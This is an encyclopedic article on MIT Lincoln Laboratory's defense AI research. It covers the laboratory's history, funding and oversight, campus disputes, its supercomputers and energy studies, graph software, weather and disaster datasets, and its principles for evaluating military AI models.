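# MIT Lincoln Laboratory's AI research for defense

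## What Lincoln Laboratory is and how its AI work is organized

MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a research center in Lexington, Massachusetts, that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs for the US Department of Defense. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and the laboratory's recent documents use that name. *Eric Evans* (2025), a biography of the laboratory's former director from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, puts the laboratory's staff at 4,500. They design and build prototypes of radars, satellites, communication systems and software, then hand the designs to the military or to companies for production. The laboratory has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. Today it builds AI prototypes, runs supercomputers for AI, and develops methods for testing whether a military AI system is reliable.

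### Air defense and the first AI programs

MIT Lincoln Laboratory was founded to help defend the United States against Soviet bombers. *Then and now* (Foy and Gaines, 2026) recounts that the Air Force asked MIT for help in 1949, once Soviet aircraft could carry atomic bombs to the United States, and that the Air Force, Army and Navy signed a charter for Project Lincoln on July 26, 1951. MIT's president, James Killian, had reservations about running such a laboratory. Its planners expected the work to take five years, and the encyclopedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* reports that managers promised to pay new employees' moving expenses when it ended. The laboratory's task was to develop the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), in which radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a digital computer. The computer merged the readings into tracks and displayed them on screens,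 where operators identified intruders and directed interceptors toward them. A trial network of roughly 10 to 15 radars around Cape Cod showed that the idea worked, and industry then built the system across the continent.

SAGE left the laboratory with some of the best computers in the world and people who wanted to use them for other work. Martinez (2019), in *AI Study*, credits the laboratory's Memory Test Computer as the first machine to simulate a neural network, and reports that Marvin Minsky, later the first director of MIT's AI laboratory, was on the staff from 1956 to 1960. Minsky's supervisor was Oliver Selfridge, who presented Pandemonium, a design for pattern recognition, at a symposium in England in 1958.

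Pandemonium consists of small programs, which Selfridge called demons, arranged in layers. The bottom layer holds the input, such as the image of a letter. Each demon in the second layer computes one feature of the input, such as whether it contains a horizontal bar. The next layer has a cognitive demon for each possible answer. Each cognitive demon multiplies the feature values by its own weights and adds them up. Selfridge compared this total to a shriek that gets louder the better the evidence fits. A final decision demon picks the answer with the largest total. The program learns by adjusting the weights and keeping changes that improve its score, and by replacing features that contribute little. Selfridge's trial problem was telling dots from dashes in hand-keyed Morse code. Neural-network classifiers still end by computing weighted sums and choosing the largest, but they learn their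 features by a different method.

BASEBALL, a program that Bert Green, Alice Wolf, Carol Chomsky and Kenneth Laughery described in 1961, answered typed English questions about one season of American League games. It looked up each word in a dictionary, grouped the words into phrases, and reduced the question to a list of attributes with a blank in it. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became a team, a month, a day and an unknown place. The program then searched its stored games for matching entries and filled in the blank. It could handle only single-clause questions that didn't contain "and," "or" or words such as "most."

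Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student working at the laboratory, wrote a program in 1963 that reconstructed three-dimensional shapes from photographs. It found edges where brightness changed sharply, fitted straight lines to them, and joined the lines into polygons. It then searched for a way to stretch, rotate and place one of three stored solids (a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism) so that its projection matched the polygons. A single photograph doesn't determine an object's distance, so Roberts had the program assume that every object rested on the ground or on another object. The program could then draw the scene from a different viewpoint. Roberts used the laboratory's TX-2 computer, and the names of the laboratory's current AI supercomputers still begin with TX.

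All three programs worked in small, closed domains. The laboratory still pursues the same lines of work in classifying signals, interpreting language and extracting objects from images.

### Who pays for the laboratory and who controls it

Lincoln is a federally funded research and development center, a type of research organization that gets most of its funding from the US government and is run by an outside body under a long-term agreement. MIT runs Lincoln. The federal acquisition rule *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires the agreement to be in writing, establish the center's mission and provide for periodic reevaluation. There are 42 such centers, and Lincoln is the largest of those that are Defense Department research and development laboratories.

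MIT Lincoln Laboratory's primary sponsor is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The Air Force administers the laboratory's contract from Hanscom Air Force Base. According to the laboratory's guide for defense customers, all federally sponsored work runs through that one contract, so even a project for NASA or the Federal Aviation Administration passes through it. In the laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), the Department of War accounts for 94% of funding. Each year, a committee of senior defense officials reviews the proposed program and a five-year plan. Its members include the heads of the Missile Defense Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the research agency DARPA.

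MIT manages the laboratory and recovers its costs without charging a fee. It appoints an advisory board, which meets twice a year and reports to the provost. The Air Force renewed the arrangement in 2025 for five years, with an option for five more. According to ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation*, the contract is worth $12.21 billion and runs through March 31, 2030. The government may order up to that amount, and its first allocation was $400,000. An Air Force account, Collins's *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, gives about $30 billion for ten years, but that sum also covers a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

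The laboratory may not manufacture products, compete with industry or work for commercial companies, because centers of this kind have special access to government data and help with work close to the government's own functions. A company with the same access could steer a requirement toward its own product or exploit what it had learned about a rival. MITRE, which runs several other centers, says in *FFRDCs* (2025) that the centers receive this access in exchange for staying free of organizational conflicts of interest. In practice, Lincoln develops technology only as far as the prototype. It counted 55 government-directed transfers of technology to military programs or industry in 2025.

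This matters for AI assurance, the work of gathering evidence that an AI system will do its task acceptably and that its risks are known and managed. A tester with nothing to sell has no commercial reason to pass a bad product. The rule does less to address the laboratory's dependence on the military, which provides nearly all its money, so the laboratory still has reason to keep its sponsors content. It also builds some of the prototypes it evaluates.

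Eric Evans, the laboratory's eleventh director, led it from 2006 to 2024. In February 2022, while still director, he also became chair of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, as Nextgov reported in *MIT Lab Director Named as New Defense Science Board Chair* (2022). Melissa Choi, an assistant director who had spent nearly 25 years at the laboratory, succeeded him on July 1, 2024 and still held the post in October 2026.

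### The dispute at MIT over military research

Protesters raised Killian's doubts again, more forcefully, during the Vietnam War. On March 4, 1969, scientists and students at MIT stopped work for a day to protest the military uses of research. That autumn, demonstrators targeted the university's two large defense laboratories, especially the Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge, where Charles Stark Draper's engineers designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The protesters argued that a university should not design weapons and that secret work did not belong in an institution devoted to open inquiry. Draper and his staff replied that their work supported deterrence and that they had used the same skills to guide Apollo to the Moon. They also doubted that civilian funding would replace the military contracts.

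A review panel under William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school, advised MIT to keep both Lincoln and the Instrumentation Laboratory while moving them toward more civilian research. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who sat on the panel, opposed the weapons work but also opposed divesting the laboratories, because the same work would continue elsewhere with nobody on campus watching it. In 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that MIT would divest the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed for Draper, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln, and the usual explanation is that Draper's engineers carried weapon systems through to deployment, whereas Lincoln concentrated on research and electronics. It probably also helped that Lincoln was beside an air base some miles from the students.

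MIT still responds to the complaint about secrecy largely by keeping classified and export-controlled projects at Lincoln, away from campus. MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* warns professors that such research is open only to US citizens and other authorized persons, which can exclude students and postdoctoral researchers and limit publication. MIT has also tried to bring the campus and the laboratory closer. A standing faculty committee promotes joint research projects, following the recommendation of a 1989 report.

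The argument resumed in the spring of 2024, when students camped on an MIT lawn and demanded an end to research funded by Israel's Ministry of Defense. Those grants went to campus laboratories, not Lincoln. President Sally Kornbluth answered that professors have the academic freedom to seek funding within MIT policy and US law. Her reply fits Lincoln poorly, because MIT itself holds the Lincoln contract and no individual professor chose the sponsor. MIT's leaders instead defend Lincoln as a national service. When the Air Force renewed the contract in 2025, the vice president for research, Ian Waitz, told MIT News, in *MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a workhorse for national security*, that the laboratory had been "a difference-maker" for the country's safety and economy. His claim is about the laboratory's usefulness, which the protesters of 1969 had mostly granted while questioning whether a university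 should provide it.

### Where the AI work sits

MIT Lincoln Laboratory does its research in nine technical divisions, several of which work on AI. Its chart *Organization of Technical Groups* (May 12, 2025) lists one group with AI in its name, Group 52, AI Technology and Systems. That group belongs to Division 5, which covers cyber security and information sciences and also includes the supercomputing center. Division 10, which works on surveillance and tactical systems, contains Group 102, Embedded and Open Systems. Embedded computing uses processors built into the aircraft, radar or vehicle they serve. Other divisions also use machine learning, as the air traffic staff do in the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

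The laboratory's website now also lists a group called *Embedded and AI Systems*. The site gives no group number, but this is probably Group 102 renamed, since that is the only group on the 2025 chart with "embedded" in its name and the subject matter fits. The group applies AI to sensor data, decision support and autonomous missions, with an emphasis on hardware deployed with troops. It also works on trust in AI, so Group 52 is not the only group researching reliability. Its projects include the Responsible AI Toolbox, a set of open-source tools for designing and evaluating models.

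The group works closely with the AI Accelerator, a joint research program that MIT and the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, began in 2019. A project usually has three leads: an MIT professor who directs the research, a Lincoln scientist who leads the laboratory's share, and an officer or other Air Force representative who joins the team and connects it with possible users. DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Research* lists 15 projects. It names an Air Force liaison for all of them and a Lincoln lead for all but one, a project on explaining AI decisions to human partners.

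Daniela Rus's team at MIT, with Bryan Reid at Lincoln, is developing a "guardian" that watches over a human operator and suggests actions when something unexpected happens. Another team wants to make language models truthful and secure enough for military use and is compiling questions about maps to test models that interpret images. Other teams work on weather forecasting, satellite tracking, radio interference and robots that search for survivors. One project studies AI agents that negotiate with each other to settle disputes.

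When the program launched, the Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year on it. The program has since started more than 20 projects and involved more than 150 faculty members, researchers and students, and it was still running when the laboratory published its latest annual report in June 2026. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, itself a partner in the program, claims practical results for at least one team, whose methods for analyzing network traffic have reached Nvidia and US Cyber Command's training environment, though adoption alone does not show how well the methods perform in use.

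The laboratory also trains students and military officers. It founded the Beaver Works center with MIT's School of Engineering in 2010, and the center's summer institute for high school students grew from 46 students in 2016 to more than 440 in 2026, with AI among its 14 courses (Parde, *Beaver Works Summer Institute*, 2026). In 2025, 23 military officers held fellowships at the laboratory, including an Army colonel studying how the Army should protect its AI systems from attack.

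### The 2019 AI study

*Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, January 2019) is the fullest statement of how the laboratory thinks about AI. It reports the results of a study of the field that the Director's Office had requested from Division 5. The study covered only "narrow" AI, defined as computer systems that augment human intelligence in tasks such as perceiving, classifying and reasoning. Its main product was a standard architecture, a diagram of everything that has to work between a sensor and a person making a decision.

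For example, a satellite or aircraft records an image of a vehicle, which enters the system as raw data. In data conditioning, people and software put the image into a common format, attach labels and flag gaps or errors. Martinez and colleagues call the result information. Machine-learning algorithms turn this information into knowledge, here the vehicle's make, model and color. Human–machine teaming then turns knowledge into insight by presenting the finding in a form that helps an analyst choose a course of action. The insight then goes to users, whose feedback goes back into the system. Computing hardware, from data centers to small processors in the field, supports every step. So does "robust AI," which covers explaining results, performance metrics, verification and validation, security against attack, and questions of policy, ethics and safety.

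In this scheme, how much a machine may do alone depends on the confidence in its decision and the consequence of an error. Martinez and colleagues allow a system to operate independently only where confidence is high and the consequence is low, as in spam filtering. Most military uses combine uncertain confidence with high stakes, so they want the machine to advise and a human to decide. The scheme leaves open the hard part, which is establishing how much confidence a system deserves in conditions its designers did not foresee.

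The emphasis on the whole chain came partly from history. In the breakthroughs that the study examined, success came an average of 18 years after the algorithm was invented, but only about three years after a suitable dataset was released. Good data seemed to be scarcer than good algorithms, and the military is short of it. According to slides that Martinez presented later in 2019, companies have plenty of labeled data, fast connections and users who tolerate mistakes, while the armed forces have few labels, connections that drop out, and opponents who will try to deceive the system.

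Martinez and colleagues sorted their recommendations into three periods. Within two years, AI should extract useful content from many kinds of data. Within three to four, it should support groups of people and machines working together. After five years or more, it should reason from context, for instance by taking into account that a suspicious vehicle is parked at a compound with known terrorist links. For each part of the architecture they proposed specific investments:

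- common database formats and automatic labeling, to shorten data conditioning;
- algorithms that need fewer labeled examples;
- processors fast enough for real-time use in the field, on little power;
- more research on human–machine teaming, which they considered one of the most neglected areas;
- metrics for robustness, countermeasures against adversarial attacks, and "red teams" that try to break a system before an enemy does.

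They also urged the government to stop developing AI in slow, sequential steps and instead have researchers put early prototypes in front of users and revise them. A solution that meets 80% of the need on time can be worth more than a complete one that arrives too late. Because private companies were spending far more than the government, the department should adapt commercial methods where it could and save its own money for problems that companies would not solve. This advice has held up better than the timetable. Commercial laboratories produced the large language models that brought a good deal of contextual reasoning into ordinary use, while needs specific to defense, such as working with poor connections and under deliberate attack, remained. Those who wrote the study worked in the division whose research they were planning, although reviewers from other parts of the laboratory checked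 their work.

In May 2019, Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues published a companion report, *AI Enabling Technologies*, explaining the technology behind each stage of the same architecture. They expanded on a chapter that Vijay Gadepally had written for the January study. Their running example was a collection of one million three-second videos, each labeled with one of about 380 actions, such as barking or clapping. The best entries in a 2018 competition ranked the correct label first about 30% of the time and in their top five about 60% of the time. Gadepally and colleagues cited an estimate that data conditioning takes nearly 80% of the effort of building an AI application. Much of that effort goes into combining databases that were never designed to work together, because linking every pair of N systems directly requires close to N² connectors. Laboratory researchers helped build BigDAWG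 to address this problem. It gives programmers one common interface and translates each query into the language of the database that holds the data.

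## Supercomputers, software and public datasets

### The machines in Holyoke

The Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center keeps its machines in Holyoke, in western Massachusetts, and runs them on carbon-free electricity. Thousands of the laboratory's researchers use them, along with collaborators on the MIT campus. The center specializes in interactive computing, which MGHPCC's *Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center (LLSC)* describes as an extension of a researcher's desktop computer. Users can start a large parallel job from their desktops and get the answer quickly, without being experts in parallel programming. A conventional supercomputer holds each job in a queue until enough processors are free.

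TX-GAIA, which the center installed in 2019, contains 896 Nvidia V100 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Its manufacturer, HPE (2019), reported a measured speed of 4.725 petaflops, or 4.725 quadrillion calculations per second, and a peak of 100 "AI petaflops." TX-GAIN followed in the summer of 2025, with more than 600 newer GPUs and a peak of two "AI exaflops," or 2,000 AI petaflops. MIT News' *Lincoln Lab unveils the most powerful AI supercomputer at any US university* based its headline claim on that figure.

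AI exaflops count arithmetic on short numbers. Scientific programs usually store each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors and work well with 16 bits or even 8, which give about three digits or fewer. Short numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process many more of them per second. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers, times each machine on the LINPACK test, which involves solving a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic.

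The AI figures are also theoretical. HPE calculated TX-GAIA's 100 AI petaflops by multiplying the machine's 896 GPUs by the 112 teraflops Nvidia specifies for each. TX-GAIN's two exaflops equal about 3.3 petaflops per GPU. An Nvidia H100 can reach that rate only in 8-bit arithmetic when half the numbers are zeros it can skip.

| Machine | 64-bit LINPACK speed, measured | Low-precision speed |
|---|---|---|
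| TX-GAIA (2019) | 4.7 petaflops | 100 petaflops, theoretical |
| TX-GAIN (2025) | 13.4 petaflops | 2,000 petaflops, theoretical |
| El Capitan | 1,809 petaflops | 16,700 petaflops, measured |

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ranked second in the world in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It is about 135 times as fast as TX-GAIN in Holyoke on LINPACK, a 64-bit test. El Capitan's 1.8 exaflops is a LINPACK result, so it cannot be compared directly with TX-GAIN's advertised two AI exaflops. Between TX-GAIA and TX-GAIN, the advertised AI speed grew twentyfold and the LINPACK speed less than threefold.

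TOP500 lists an HP cluster that appears to be TX-GAIN, since its site, year and GPU count are consistent with that machine. It ranked 114th in June 2025 and reached 32% of its theoretical 64-bit speed, compared with 66% for Microsoft's Eagle, which also uses H100s. Part of the gap is probably due to the networks connecting the GPUs, because Eagle uses InfiniBand, which is designed for supercomputers, while TX-GAIN uses ordinary Ethernet. A slow network would matter less for jobs that need only a few GPUs.

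The largest commercial AI data centers far exceed TX-GAIN in power and computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at an estimated 1,037 megawatts. TX-GAIN's GPUs would need less than half a megawatt even at 700 watts each. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026 as equivalent to 760,000 H100s, more than 1,000 times TX-GAIN's. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power figures to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, but an error of that size would not change the comparison.

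TX-GAIN is far too small to train a leading language model. It suits the specialized models the laboratory builds, such as those that analyze radar signatures, fill gaps in weather data or find anomalies in network traffic. Rafael Jaimes, who works on biological defense at the laboratory, uses it to model larger proteins and more of their interactions than he could before.

### The survey of AI chips

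Government sponsors began asking the center about new AI chips around 2018, when start-ups and large companies were announcing them in quick succession. Albert Reuther and his colleagues have kept a survey of these chips since then. According to Wahl's *Supercomputing researchers document evolution of AI hardware* (2026), the survey covered 57 chips at first and more than 120 in the 2025 edition.

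*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) plots each product's peak power on the horizontal axis and its peak operations per second on the vertical. The marker's shape shows the precision of the arithmetic, and its color shows whether the product is a chip, a card or a complete system. Both scales are logarithmic, so products with the same efficiency lie along a diagonal. The survey's public data file, described in *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* (Reuther), lists one card at 86 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 watts, or about 290 billion operations per joule.

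The points fall into five groups, from chips that use less than a watt to listen for a spoken "wake word", through chips for small drones and self-driving vehicles, to data-center systems that draw kilowatts. Power draw often determines which chip a drone designer picks, because the battery limits the available power no matter how fast the chip is.

By the 2025 edition, 8-bit integers had become the usual format for running a trained model and 16-bit numbers for training one. Some developers had also successfully trained generative models with 8 or even 4 bits. The 2022 edition had attributed the growth in performance to smaller transistors and lower precision. A buyer who compares the peak speeds of two generations of chips may therefore be comparing speeds for different number formats.

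Reuther and colleagues also sorted the chips by design. A general-purpose processor can run any program but does relatively few calculations at once. A GPU does many more, and programmers can adapt code for it in seconds or minutes. Chips such as Google's TPU and Cerebras's processors arrange their arithmetic units in grids and fix the movement of data in advance. This makes them more efficient, but changing the code can take minutes or hours. A chip custom-built for one computation is the most efficient but takes months to redesign. Few companies sell such chips for AI because customers keep changing models. Nvidia still led the data-center market, although the survey team considered AMD, Groq and Cerebras significant competitors. Several smaller companies had dropped out since the 2023 edition, including Untether AI, whose staff AMD hired.

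The survey's main weakness is that its figures come from manufacturers and the trade press. Peak speed is what a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. When a language model generates text, those units often sit idle while the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, and the plot doesn't show memory speed. It also leaves out companies that withhold their numbers. Reuther and colleagues defend peak figures as the most effective way to sort products into groups. The figures are good enough for that, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two similar chips, which a buyer should time on the intended model. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the center uses the survey to decide which GPUs to consider for its next machines.

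### Cutting the energy that AI uses

GPU manufacturers let owners cap the power a GPU draws. A cap slows the GPU, so it saves energy only if the drop in power more than offsets the extra running time. Suppose a cap cuts average power by 20% and lengthens a training run by 5%. Energy is average power multiplied by time, so the run uses 0.80 × 1.05 = 0.84 of the original energy, a saving of 16%. If the same cap lengthened the run by 25%, it would save no energy, since 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.

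McDonald, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Great Power, Great Responsibility*, trained BERT, an early language model, on 16 V100 GPUs with power limits of 100, 150, 200 and the usual 250 watts per GPU. At 150 watts, training took 8.5% longer and used 12.3% less energy. These results imply that average power fell by only about 19% (0.877 ÷ 1.085 = 0.81), although the limit was 40% lower, because the GPUs had not been drawing their full 250 watts throughout. Across runs on 2 to more than 400 GPUs, the 150-watt cap reduced energy use by an average of 13.7% and increased training time by 6.8%. Frey, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Resource Usage for Efficient Distributed Deep Learning*, found that a 200-watt cap saved energy at 128 GPUs without slowing training. A cap changes only the speed of the calculations, so the trained model is the same.

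A tighter power cap can save less energy than a looser one. When McDonald and colleagues ran the trained BERT model, a 150-watt cap cut energy use by 24.2% and made the run take 22.7% longer, while a 100-watt cap more than doubled the time and saved only 11%. The best limit also depends on the hardware, and one older GPU, the T4, did best at its default setting. The team also measured cooling overhead at their data center. In January 2020 the whole facility used 1.05 units of energy for each unit that reached the computers, and in July it used 1.49. Delaying a long job from summer to winter would therefore reduce its energy use by about 30%.

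*Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,676 GPU jobs from the center's daily work that ran under a power cap with more than 100,000 that did not. The capped jobs drew 10.1 watts less on average, but the caps were not assigned at random, so the two groups might have differed anyway. When the researchers matched each job with the most similar one from the other group, the difference shrank to about 4.7 watts, or roughly 7% of the average draw. The effect is small because the average job kept its GPU only 32% busy and so seldom reached the cap. Among jobs that kept it more than 70% busy, the matched difference was 10 to 12 watts.

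These results are more modest than the center's publicity suggested. MIT's *New tools are available to help reduce the energy* (2023) reported that the caps had made the GPUs run about 30 degrees Fahrenheit (17 degrees Celsius) cooler. Zhao and colleagues found a drop of 4.8 degrees Celsius before matching and 2 to 2.6 degrees afterward. They also warned that users who noticed slower jobs might request more GPUs and cancel the saving, but they did not test this.

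Stopping weak training runs early saves much more. Developers often train a model in hundreds or thousands of configurations to find the best settings. The center's software tracks how fast each configuration learns, predicts how well it will finish, and stops those that look unpromising. MIT reported an 80% reduction in training energy. For example, if 90 of 100 runs stop after a tenth of their training, the search uses as much energy as 10 + 9 = 19 full runs, a saving of 81%. The saving applies to searches over many configurations, so a developer who already knows the right settings would gain nothing.

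Later work by others supports the prediction step. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), a statistical model used the first five passes through the training data to predict the final accuracy of 23,788 image classifiers. It explained 92% to 99% of the variation in accuracy on runs held back for testing. The researchers cautioned that accurate early predictions do not make it safe to end runs without human oversight. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

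A model that millions of people use can consume more energy answering them than it took to train. In *From Words to Watts*, Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured the energy used to answer prompts by three sizes of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. They took 4,096 prompts from each of two collections, one of general instructions and one of school mathematics problems, and divided the GPUs' total energy use by the number of responses or tokens (word fragments) generated. With the smallest model, the newer A100 GPUs answered up to twice as fast as V100s but drew more power. With the largest, which has 65 billion parameters, the gain in speed was so small that it might not have justified the extra power.

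The largest model used roughly 3 to 4 joules per token. At 4 joules, a 250-token answer takes 1,000 joules, or 0.28 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in 100 seconds. The figure is useful as a measurement of one 2023 setup, but it is a poor guide to today's chatbots. It leaves out cooling and everything in the computer except the GPUs, but the team also did not use energy-saving methods that commercial services rely on, such as continuously regrouping requests to keep the GPUs busy.

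Zhao and colleagues also found that capping power at 175 watts on four A100s saved 22% to 24% of the energy and made the same model 5% to 8% slower. Researchers elsewhere have since turned to standard tests and prediction. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) introduced a common way to measure energy per token on different hardware and software. *WattGPU* (2026) predicts power and delay for GPUs and models that nobody has yet measured together, and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy by calculation. Both 2026 papers cite the Lincoln study.

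### Graphs as matrices

Much of the data that defense analysts handle consists of links, such as which computer sent traffic to which. Jeremy Kepner, who heads the supercomputing center, and his colleagues developed D4M, software that stores these links in associative arrays. An associative array is a table whose rows and columns have names, such as network addresses, instead of numbers. D4M stores only the nonzero values, which saves a lot of space because most pairs of computers never communicate. Users can add and multiply these tables like matrices.

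Suppose that computer A sends traffic to B and C, and B sends traffic to C. With senders as rows and receivers as columns, the table is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the vector (1, 0, 0), which has a 1 in A's place and 0 elsewhere, by the table shows where A sends traffic. The result for column B is 1×1 + 0×0 + 0×0 = 1. Column C also gives 1 and column A gives 0, so the answer is (0, 1, 1), which means A sends traffic to B and C. Multiplying that answer by the table again gives (0, 0, 1), because C is the only computer A can reach in exactly two steps. On a network with millions of computers, the same multiplication can follow links from many starting points at once, and parallel computers are good at multiplying matrices.

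GraphBLAS turns this idea into a standard set of operations. Kepner worked on it with researchers from universities and companies, who published the first full specification for the C programming language in 2017. GraphBLAS lets a programmer change what "add" and "multiply" mean. If the cells hold distances, replacing multiplication with addition and addition with "take the smaller" makes the same procedure find shortest routes. A programmer writes the algorithm once, and hardware specialists can tune the underlying operations for each chip. MathWorks uses an implementation by Tim Davis of Texas A&M University to multiply sparse matrices in its MATLAB software. The approach is less natural for algorithms that must visit one node at a time.

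Since 2017 the laboratory has helped run GraphChallenge, a competition that gives entrants the same graphs and problems so that they can compare their speeds. One task is to count triangles, groups of three nodes that all link to each other. Another is to run very large neural networks in which most connections are missing. Unlike the chip survey, the competition provides measured times on defined tasks. Entrants present their results at the IEEE High Performance Extreme Computing conference (HPEC), an annual meeting that grew out of a Lincoln workshop. Laboratory staff help organize HPEC and have published much of their work there, including the chip survey and the LLaMA study.

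In 2021 the center also released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a set of logs from its own computers that record how jobs used processors, memory and file storage, along with physical conditions in the data center. In an accompanying challenge, entrants examine a job's hardware use and try to identify what kind of neural network it is training. An operator who could do this reliably could give each job suitable hardware without reading the user's code. Commercial operators rarely publish such logs, so outside researchers have few other ways to test their ideas on real workloads.

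### Storm and disaster images

Mark Veillette, Siddharth Samsi and Christopher Mattioli released SEVIR, a collection of storm images, in 2020 with support from the AI Accelerator. It holds more than 10,000 weather events in about a terabyte of data. Each event covers a 384-by-384-kilometer area of the United States for four hours, with a new image every five minutes. The images come from three satellite channels (one visible and two infrared), a satellite lightning detector, and ground radar that estimates how much water is in the air above each point. These sources are already aligned in space and time, so research groups don't each have to repeat that slow work.

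The three researchers set two main problems. In the first, a model receives about an hour of radar images and predicts the next hour. In the second, it uses only satellite and lightning data to estimate what radar would show, which would help forecasters over oceans, where there is little radar. Their baseline for both was a U-Net, a neural network that shrinks an image to find its broad patterns and then restores the detail. Training it to minimize the average squared error produced blurred forecasts, because when a storm might move in several directions, averaging the possibilities gives the lowest expected error. The blur hides the small, intense storm cores that matter most to pilots.

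Other groups have adopted SEVIR as a standard test. Zhihan Gao and colleagues used it in 2022 to evaluate Earthformer, a forecasting model based on the transformer, the design behind language models. They scored each forecast by dividing its hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, then averaging over several storm intensities. Repeating the last radar image scored 0.26, a U-Net scored 0.36 and Earthformer scored 0.44. Even Earthformer's forecasts produced more misses and false alarms combined than hits.

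In 2024, Veillette and colleagues followed SEVIR with TorNet, a set of more than 200,000 radar samples, 13,587 of which show tornadoes. Their baseline model detected about half of the weaker EF-1 tornadoes and over 85% of those rated EF-2 or higher.

The Low Altitude Disaster Imagery (LADI) dataset is meant to help emergency managers find useful photographs after a hurricane or flood. Volunteers of the Civil Air Patrol, an auxiliary of the Air Force, may take tens of thousands of pictures from small aircraft, but only a few show damage such as a washed-out road or a flooded house. Models trained on ordinary photographs do poorly on these pictures, which show the ground at a slant and from many heights. Jeffrey Liu and colleagues at the laboratory released the first version of the dataset in 2019. They paid online workers to label the images with categories such as damage, infrastructure and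 water.

A second version, in 2024, contains about 10,000 photographs from federally declared emergencies between 2015 and 2023. This time trained Civil Air Patrol volunteers chose the labels, which should make them more reliable. The 12 labels include flooded structures, damaged roads and two levels of building damage, and one photograph can have several. The laboratory published two trained classifiers as baselines alongside the images, so that an emergency agency could sort photographs without training its own model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology used the first version as training data in its TRECVID competition from 2020 to 2022, in which teams searched aerial disaster video for features such as flooding and rubble.

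## How the laboratory tests whether a military AI model is reliable

The laboratory's 2019 AI study tied a machine's independence to the confidence it deserves but did not settle how to establish that confidence. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) addressed that question for the Pentagon's testers in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*. Much of their advice was already standard practice in machine learning, but they repeated it because "in many cases, the defense community has not adhered to best practices." They named no programs and gave no counts, so an outsider cannot tell how common the failure was.

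### The 2021 evaluation principles

Brown and colleagues divide the work among three parties. A developer, such as a contractor or a government laboratory, builds the model. An evaluator, often a government team or an independent outside body, tests it on data the developer has not seen. The operator, usually someone in the armed forces, uses the model and monitors its performance. Developers work toward the test they have to pass, so a bad test produces bad models. If the test measures accuracy on a known set of images, a model that has memorized those images can score higher than one that works on new images.

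They make four recommendations to evaluators:

- use test data varied and plentiful enough to represent what the model will meet in the field;
- keep the test data out of the design and training of the model;
- measure how performance changes when inputs change slightly;
- measure performance under distribution shift, for example on data from a new sensor or a new type of threat.

A large test set can still be unrepresentative. Suppose a vehicle detector is right on 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images. It would score 91.5% on a test set with nine day images for every night image, but 77.5% on missions flown half at night. Increasing the test set from 100 to 10,000 images with the same mix would cut the typical variation in measured accuracy between samples from about 3 percentage points to about 0.3, but the result would still overstate accuracy on those missions. Brown and colleagues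 therefore advise evaluators to also report results for each condition separately, since nobody may know how often each will occur.

Test data also stops measuring performance on new data once developers have seen it or used repeated scores on it to tune a model. To avoid this, the evaluator can create a new test set each time, give developers the inputs without labels and score their answers, or ask for the model and test it privately. Brown and colleagues also want developers to predict their score beforehand. A score far below the prediction suggests that the model has memorized its training data.

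### The simulated air base

Lincoln Laboratory had faced the problem of getting representative test data two decades earlier. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA paid it to compare intrusion detectors, programs that watch computers and networks for break-ins. Recordings from a real base would have exposed private messages, and the testers could not attack a working base, so the laboratory built an isolated network that imitated traffic between the internet and a fictional Air Force base called Eyrie. Scripts generated the mail, web browsing and remote logins of hundreds of simulated secretaries, programmers and managers, and a few computers appeared on the network as thousands of machines.

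The laboratory attacked a few machines on this network and recorded the results. Research groups tuned their detectors on several weeks of labeled recordings, ran them on two weeks of unlabeled ones and sent back their alerts. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe the scoring in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. An alert counted as a detection if it identified the right machine and fell within the time of an attack, usually with 60 seconds' leeway on either side. Other alerts counted as false alarms. The laboratory did not penalize a detector for missing attacks outside its stated purpose, and compared detection rates at no more than 10 false alarms a day.

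Eight groups entered 18 systems in the 1999 test, which included more than 200 attacks. On average, the best system in each attack category detected 72% of undisguised attacks carried over from 1998 but only 19% of new ones. Many systems looked for the signatures of known attacks, which did not match the new ones. A test with only familiar attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

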